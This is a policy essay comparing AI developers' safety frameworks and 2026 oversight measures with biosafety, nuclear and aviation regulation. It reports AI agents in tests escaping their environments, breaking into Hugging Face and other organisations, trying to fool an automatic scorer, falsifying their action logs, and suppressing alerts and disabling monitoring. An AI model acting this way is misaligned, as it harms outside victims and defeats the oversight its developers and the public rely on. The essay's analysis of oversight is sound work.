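Anthropic presented version 3.0 as a frank account of what had and had not worked, and stressed that it was changing the policy before it reached the higher levels. It also complained that under the old rules, a threshold that triggered very expensive safeguards, or even a pause, gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed it.

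Williams and Freund, who work at GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively. They worried most about the loss of the commitment to pause, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have warned governments more credibly than a published report can, because it would have been costly to Anthropic. They became more positive as they studied the text. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

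Williams and Freund approved only in part. They wanted firm commitments that would have placed little burden on Anthropic, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level of ability. They also thought that Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to campaign harder for regulation, and they feared that other developers would copy the weaker promises but not the new reports.

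Some critics accused Anthropic of having made the old commitment look more binding than it was, and the company's own words support them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to keep the risk acceptable, but it puts the exception for competitors in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who had defended responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0, said the new version's biggest change was its retreat from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Version 2.2, however, had made its commitment explicitly, on the first page.

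A single careless competitor is enough to cancel the second condition in the new version's appendix. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a late-2026 blog post by Tech Trenches, describes the same problem with an earlier pledge by Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. The blogger thought Anthropic would never have to honor that pledge, since at least one rival would always refuse.

"Broken promise" is slightly inaccurate, because no public evidence shows that Anthropic passed a limit that required a pause and kept going. It withdrew the promise before anyone could test it. That difference may be little comfort to people who joined or supported the company because of the promise. The commitment was supposed to hold under competitive pressure, which Anthropic gave as its main reason for dropping it. GovAI is right to prefer honesty, but Anthropic could have been equally honest in 2023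 or 2024 by stating the exception alongside the promise.

### The first threshold crossed under the new policy

Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of them dealt partly with thresholds. The threshold for automated AI research was the hardest to define. Models meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

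Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training each normally improve threefold in a year, which together gives a ninefold gain:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

Researchers who work twice as fast would not necessarily produce this result, because doubling the effort does not always double the progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that it would not count a year in which AI only made up for a slowdown elsewhere, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

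In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking they had not.

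The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's estimate for October was also about double, with a range from 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check the calculation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

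On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its expectations for future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. It had also told investors that in the past it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterward, whereas its 2023 promise to pause had depended on noticing in time.

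This announcement somewhat supports Anthropic's complaint about its old rules. The new policy attached fewer consequences to crossing the threshold, and under it the company declared the threshold crossed on the basis of a forecast, before the evidence was conclusive. The declaration commits Anthropic to the research, records and reports in its own plan, but requires a delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors applies. Those conditions also concern highly capable models, and Anthropic had not said that any particular model was highly capable.

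Anthropic chose to delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and other safeguards. It also chose to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The threshold did not cause the six-week delay, since Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a filing of October 26. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original training date or can confirm the new one. Even so, a six-week delay is a greater sacrifice than a statement of principle, and the policy did not require it.

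### Who can change the rules

The World Health Organization also gave up fixed levels in its 2020 laboratory manual, after decades of experience with them. Anthropic abandoned its higher levels before fully defining them, partly because it expected them to be impossible to meet. Only its change to ASL-3 in version 2.0 came from practical experience like the WHO's.

When Anthropic wanted to exclude more insiders from the threats its security standard covers, its own board could approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish each new version of its framework, so outsiders can object to changes, but they have no vote. By contrast, an American university that wants to lower the containment level of a genetic engineering project under NIH's rules has to ask NIH.

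The Trust has more influence over the board than this suggests, because it can appoint four of the seven directors. But the seven co-founders can dissolve it if they all agree and have the support of a majority of shareholder votes, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to override the Trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model. Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026, so a delay may also lower the value of the founders' and employees' own holdings. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

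Anthropic does not claim that this arrangement is enough. It writes in version 3.4 that the best system would probably have third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is adequate. Without such oversight, Anthropic resembles a private American laboratory that takes no federal money, holds no listed agents and can largely write its own rules.

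## 2026: containment failures, outside investigators and the first legal duties

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models being tested had left their authorized environments and broken into other organizations' computers. No regulator had approved either company's containment. Since then, independent researchers, lawmakers and a state attorney general have taken on some of the work that inspectors and accident investigators do in older industries.

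### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research prototype that the company did not plan to release. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, and switched off some safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. It relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. Their victim, Hugging Face, runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates:

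- By May 26, agents in training runs had reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.
- On July 5, another alert led responders to a server that agents had taken over. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations two days later.
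- On July 8, agents reached the internet again, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible.
- On July 20, after a new alert the day before, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved. It told Hugging Face, stopped the evaluation and informed the public the next day.
- On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research prototype. Four days later it shut down one more version from the same family.

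Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack on its own and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI took a week after the break-in ended to discover that its own agents were responsible, although it had received an alert two weeks before the break-in began. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. People who had seen the agents exchanging messages did not make clear to the leaders responsible for incident response why this mattered.

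Many of the test environments were meant to be separate but depended on the same server, which agents used first to communicate and then to escape. This was a common-cause weakness, like the flooded electrical panels at Fukushima. OpenAI has since concluded that its security controls must be independent of one another, as nuclear engineers had long advised.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models, including one for internal use only, had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Malicious code that one model published ran on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had halted external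 cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

In both cases, the developer decided what to stop and when to start again. Under NIH's rules, an American laboratory that works with genetically modified microbes at BSL-3 must immediately report even a possible exposure, whereas OpenAI's on-call staff could treat the June alert as an internal matter.

### An investigation by invitation

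When an airliner crashes in the United States, the airline has to notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) at once and preserve the wreckage and records. The NTSB is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as the manufacturer. Its investigators can enter the site, copy records and compel people to testify. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical knowledge but do not write the analysis or decide the probable cause.

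The NTSB also controls what the companies may say during an investigation. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters details about a 737 MAX 9 panel blowout that the board had not released, and the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information its investigators were gathering. The board cannot fine anyone or change a safety rule, but it recommends improvements, and the FAA has to respond to them. By law, nobody can use the board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies one less reason to hide their mistakes.

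OpenAI's incident had no investigator of this kind, so the company invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

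OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. After six days of work, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, often because OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task. This was their most important finding, and OpenAI's longer investigation had missed it or played it down. It affects the remedy because a developer can stop agents from copying answers by hiding the answers better, but agents that try to deceive whoever grades them will remain a problem in the next test.

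OpenAI gave the three researchers more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and enough computing capacity to analyse them quickly. METR took no payment for the work. Without legal powers, the researchers could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to. They concentrated on July 7 to 13. Their scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later damage to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers negotiated wording to mark the removals, and stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

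These limits left open at least the basic question of how OpenAI discovered the incident. OpenAI reported that its own alert of July 19 uncovered the connection to Hugging Face. In a lawsuit filed in November, California's lawyers wrote that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. An accident investigator would normally establish who knew what and when, but the METR and Redwood researchers had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the incident.

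They also had to delegate much of their reading to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, who said those agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions, though only on a small scale. Air crash investigators, by contrast, can usually trust the flight recorder, because an aircraft does not alter its own records. METR has since argued that AI developers should protect their recording tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

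The invited investigation was much faster than a typical NTSB investigation, whose final report often takes a year or more. Speed is valuable in an industry that replaces its products every few months, but the investigation could not establish why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would attack another company. METR had explained in July that to find such causes, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. For a deeper inquiry, they might remove parts of the training data and see whether the behavior changed.

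A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to grant "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The commenter thought that if OpenAI refused, legislators should consider requiring AI companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently severe incidents. Such a requirement seems right when an AI attacks another company, since the victim and the public have a stake in the findings and the attacking AI's developer holds most of the evidence.

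### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors permanently at nuclear power stations, normally at least two at each site, whereas accident investigators arrive after something has gone wrong. These resident inspectors have offices at the station and can enter the control room and almost anywhere else without an escort. NRC rules require the operator to let them in immediately and forbid the operator's staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

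The NRC moves resident inspectors to another site after several years so they don't become too close to the people they supervise. Inspectors also may not own shares in the companies they inspect. Operators must pay the fees that fund the system, even after an unfavorable finding, and they cannot choose their inspectors. If an inspector sees a serious problem, the NRC can send specialists, fine the operator or order the plant to shut down.

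American operators created a second system of their own in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They realised that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams include staff from other operators, who know the work well and are hard to mislead. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

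INPO cannot close a plant and relies heavily on a regulator that can. For years it criticised Philadelphia Electric, which operated the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the station to shut down after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked once the shutdown had stopped the company from earning money there. INPO sent the board a severe assessment of the company's management, and the two most senior executives left in 1988.

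Some AI developers now want to develop standards together. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed a voluntary industry effort on monitoring and other practices, which he said should complement mandatory rules rather than replace them. AI developers share the nuclear operators' fear that one company's accident could harm the whole industry, but they compete much more directly. Most American power companies served separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by teaching one another how to run a reactor. An AI developer that explains its training methods to a rival may lose customers to it.

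### The embedded evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This arrangement is similar to having resident inspectors, except that each developer chooses its own evaluators.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. By that standard, Accenture was a poor first choice. By comparison, the NRC does not let its resident inspectors own any shares in an operator.

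The arrangement Anthropic made with METR in October is much stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. It gave up the right to block METR's publications, though it can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may disclose what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed.

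Anthropic compared this arrangement to the inspectors that bank regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI laboratory. He pointed out that large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. The number of people may matter less than he suggests, since a nuclear plant usually has fewer resident inspectors than Anthropic has embedded researchers. But the NRC's inspectors check a plant against detailed rules and can call on a large agency for help. METR has to work out for itself what counts as adequate safety at an AI company, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

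The four assessors that OpenAI announced on November 16 each have a separate task:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test the four claims about subversion.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The two organisations are still discussing a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce has about six weeks to examine the quality of the company's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
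- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These are serious organisations, and the work could be useful. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Still, the new arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*) agrees the scope of each assessment in advance. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report a refusal. thezvi points out that the assessors cannot read the company's internal chat. A resident inspector's main task is to check whether a company meets its obligations, but thezvi notes that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows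 its own safety commitments.

Employees also need to feel safe talking to outsiders. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate with the company over small improvements in access after Altman had promised access like an employee's. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they make it harder for assessors to rely on frank conversations with staff.

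### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain significant changes to it within 30 days. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models. A developer that breaks these rules, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

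SB 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable, a large change from 2023. It also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that promises to pause at a certain capability and then continues may break the law, while one that promises only to consider pausing does not. The state specifies which subjects a framework must cover but does not set an acceptable level of risk.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such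 behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents met that description. By comparison, a nuclear operator must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, before anyone knows how serious it will become.

OpenAI has asked for a clearer rule. Lehane wrote that when a developer's models break through an organisation's security and access, alter or destroy its protected systems or information, the developer should have to notify the organisation promptly in writing. Such a rule would have covered Hugging Face directly, but it would not have helped much in July, because the delay came from the time OpenAI took to make the connection, and it told Hugging Face the same day it did.

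SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company who can act on the report. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a problem may have less protection under SB 53 than one who reports it to the attorney general.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI supports both laws and Illinois' SB 315, another state measure on frontier AI safety, and hopes states will agree on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt.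 In September it endorsed two California bills, one to designate qualified independent assessors and one to regulate AI auditors.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate those models, protect them against theft and attack, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

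A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. A developer that follows the Code must give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and normally has to involve independent outside evaluators. It must submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Developers can comply in another way, but they must then convince the Commission that it is adequate.

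This is the closest AI regulation has come to that of older industries, in which a public authority can inspect a product and remove it from sale. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. It is much less certain to apply to an internal American prototype, such as the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. Biosafety rules would have a similar gap if they covered only microbes that laboratories sold.

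The American federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to internal controls and independent assessments. CNBC reported that President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing". The Accord has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its four assessors in November. But nobody can enforce it in court, it gives those assessors no rights, and a company that ignored it would suffer only some damage to its reputation.

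### When a promise becomes evidence

A company that says it takes a precaution when it does not may be breaking the law by deceiving its customers, even if the precaution itself is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices in the United States, has opened an investigation of AI developers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took this argument to court on November 16, when he sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly,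 according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations.

Unlike METR and Redwood, Bonta's office has the power to issue subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the office served one on OpenAI on September 30 and now accuses the company of stonewalling the investigation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the detailed reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The reply may help OpenAI show that it acted responsibly after July, but it does not address the claim that its earlier assurances were false.

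The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, to take any profits from the alleged violations and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. The total depends heavily on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalties would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That sum is trivial for OpenAI, but California courts have sometimes counted each misleading message to the public as a separate violation. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson that were calculated this way. A court order to change how OpenAI trains and tests its models could matter more than either sum.

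Some of OpenAI's safety promises may also be duties to the state, arising from its 2025 restructuring, when it converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the attorneys general who reviewed the restructuring secured commitments on the kinds of safety decisions that preceded the attack. It says OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for how the company handled those decisions.

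If companies can be held liable for the promises they publish, cautious lawyers will advise them to promise less. Frameworks already contain many phrases such as "aims to" and "where appropriate", which a court may find too vague to have misled anyone. The lawsuit also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's report that agents working inside it had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Aviation reduces the conflict between candor and liability by keeping the NTSB's conclusions out of damages lawsuits while leaving the FAA free to punish violations. AI has no such separation, so a developer that investigates itself honestly may give the state evidence for its next lawsuit.

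SB 53 partly offsets the drawback, because large developers can no longer avoid liability by publishing nothing. They can still publish a weak framework, though, and only a regulator that sets the minimum requirements itself can prevent that.

### Who can do what

The table compares enforcement in the United States, but the last column also includes European law. "Listed agents" are those under the Select Agent Regulations.

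| | Biosafety | Nuclear power | Aviation | AI frameworks in 2023 | AI frameworks with the law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | CDC and NIH issue guidance; federal regulations cover listed agents | NRC | FAA | The developer | The developer, on subjects that California and the EU prescribe |
| Who inspects | The institution; federal inspectors where it holds listed agents | NRC, with separate reviews by INPO | FAA, partly through manufacturers' employees | Outsiders the developer invites | Outsiders the developer invites; the EU's AI Office can test models |
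| Who investigates | The institution; federal officials for listed agents | NRC and the operator | NTSB and FAA | The developer | The developer and its invited researchers; state attorneys general; the FTC; the EU's AI Office |
| Who punishes | Funding agencies; the health department for listed agents | NRC | FAA | Nobody, under the framework itself | California's attorney general through the courts; the European Commission |
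| Who can stop work | The institution and its biosafety committee; federal officials for listed agents | NRC | FAA | The developer | The developer; a court, after a lawsuit; the European Commission, for models on its market |

Since 2023, punishment has changed the most and the power to stop work the least. The NRC could close Peach Bottom as soon as it learned that operators were asleep, without first proving that the company had deceived anyone. No American agency has a comparable standing power to stop a training run. When an alert on June 27 showed that agents were misusing OpenAI's research systems, only the on-call staff could have stopped them.
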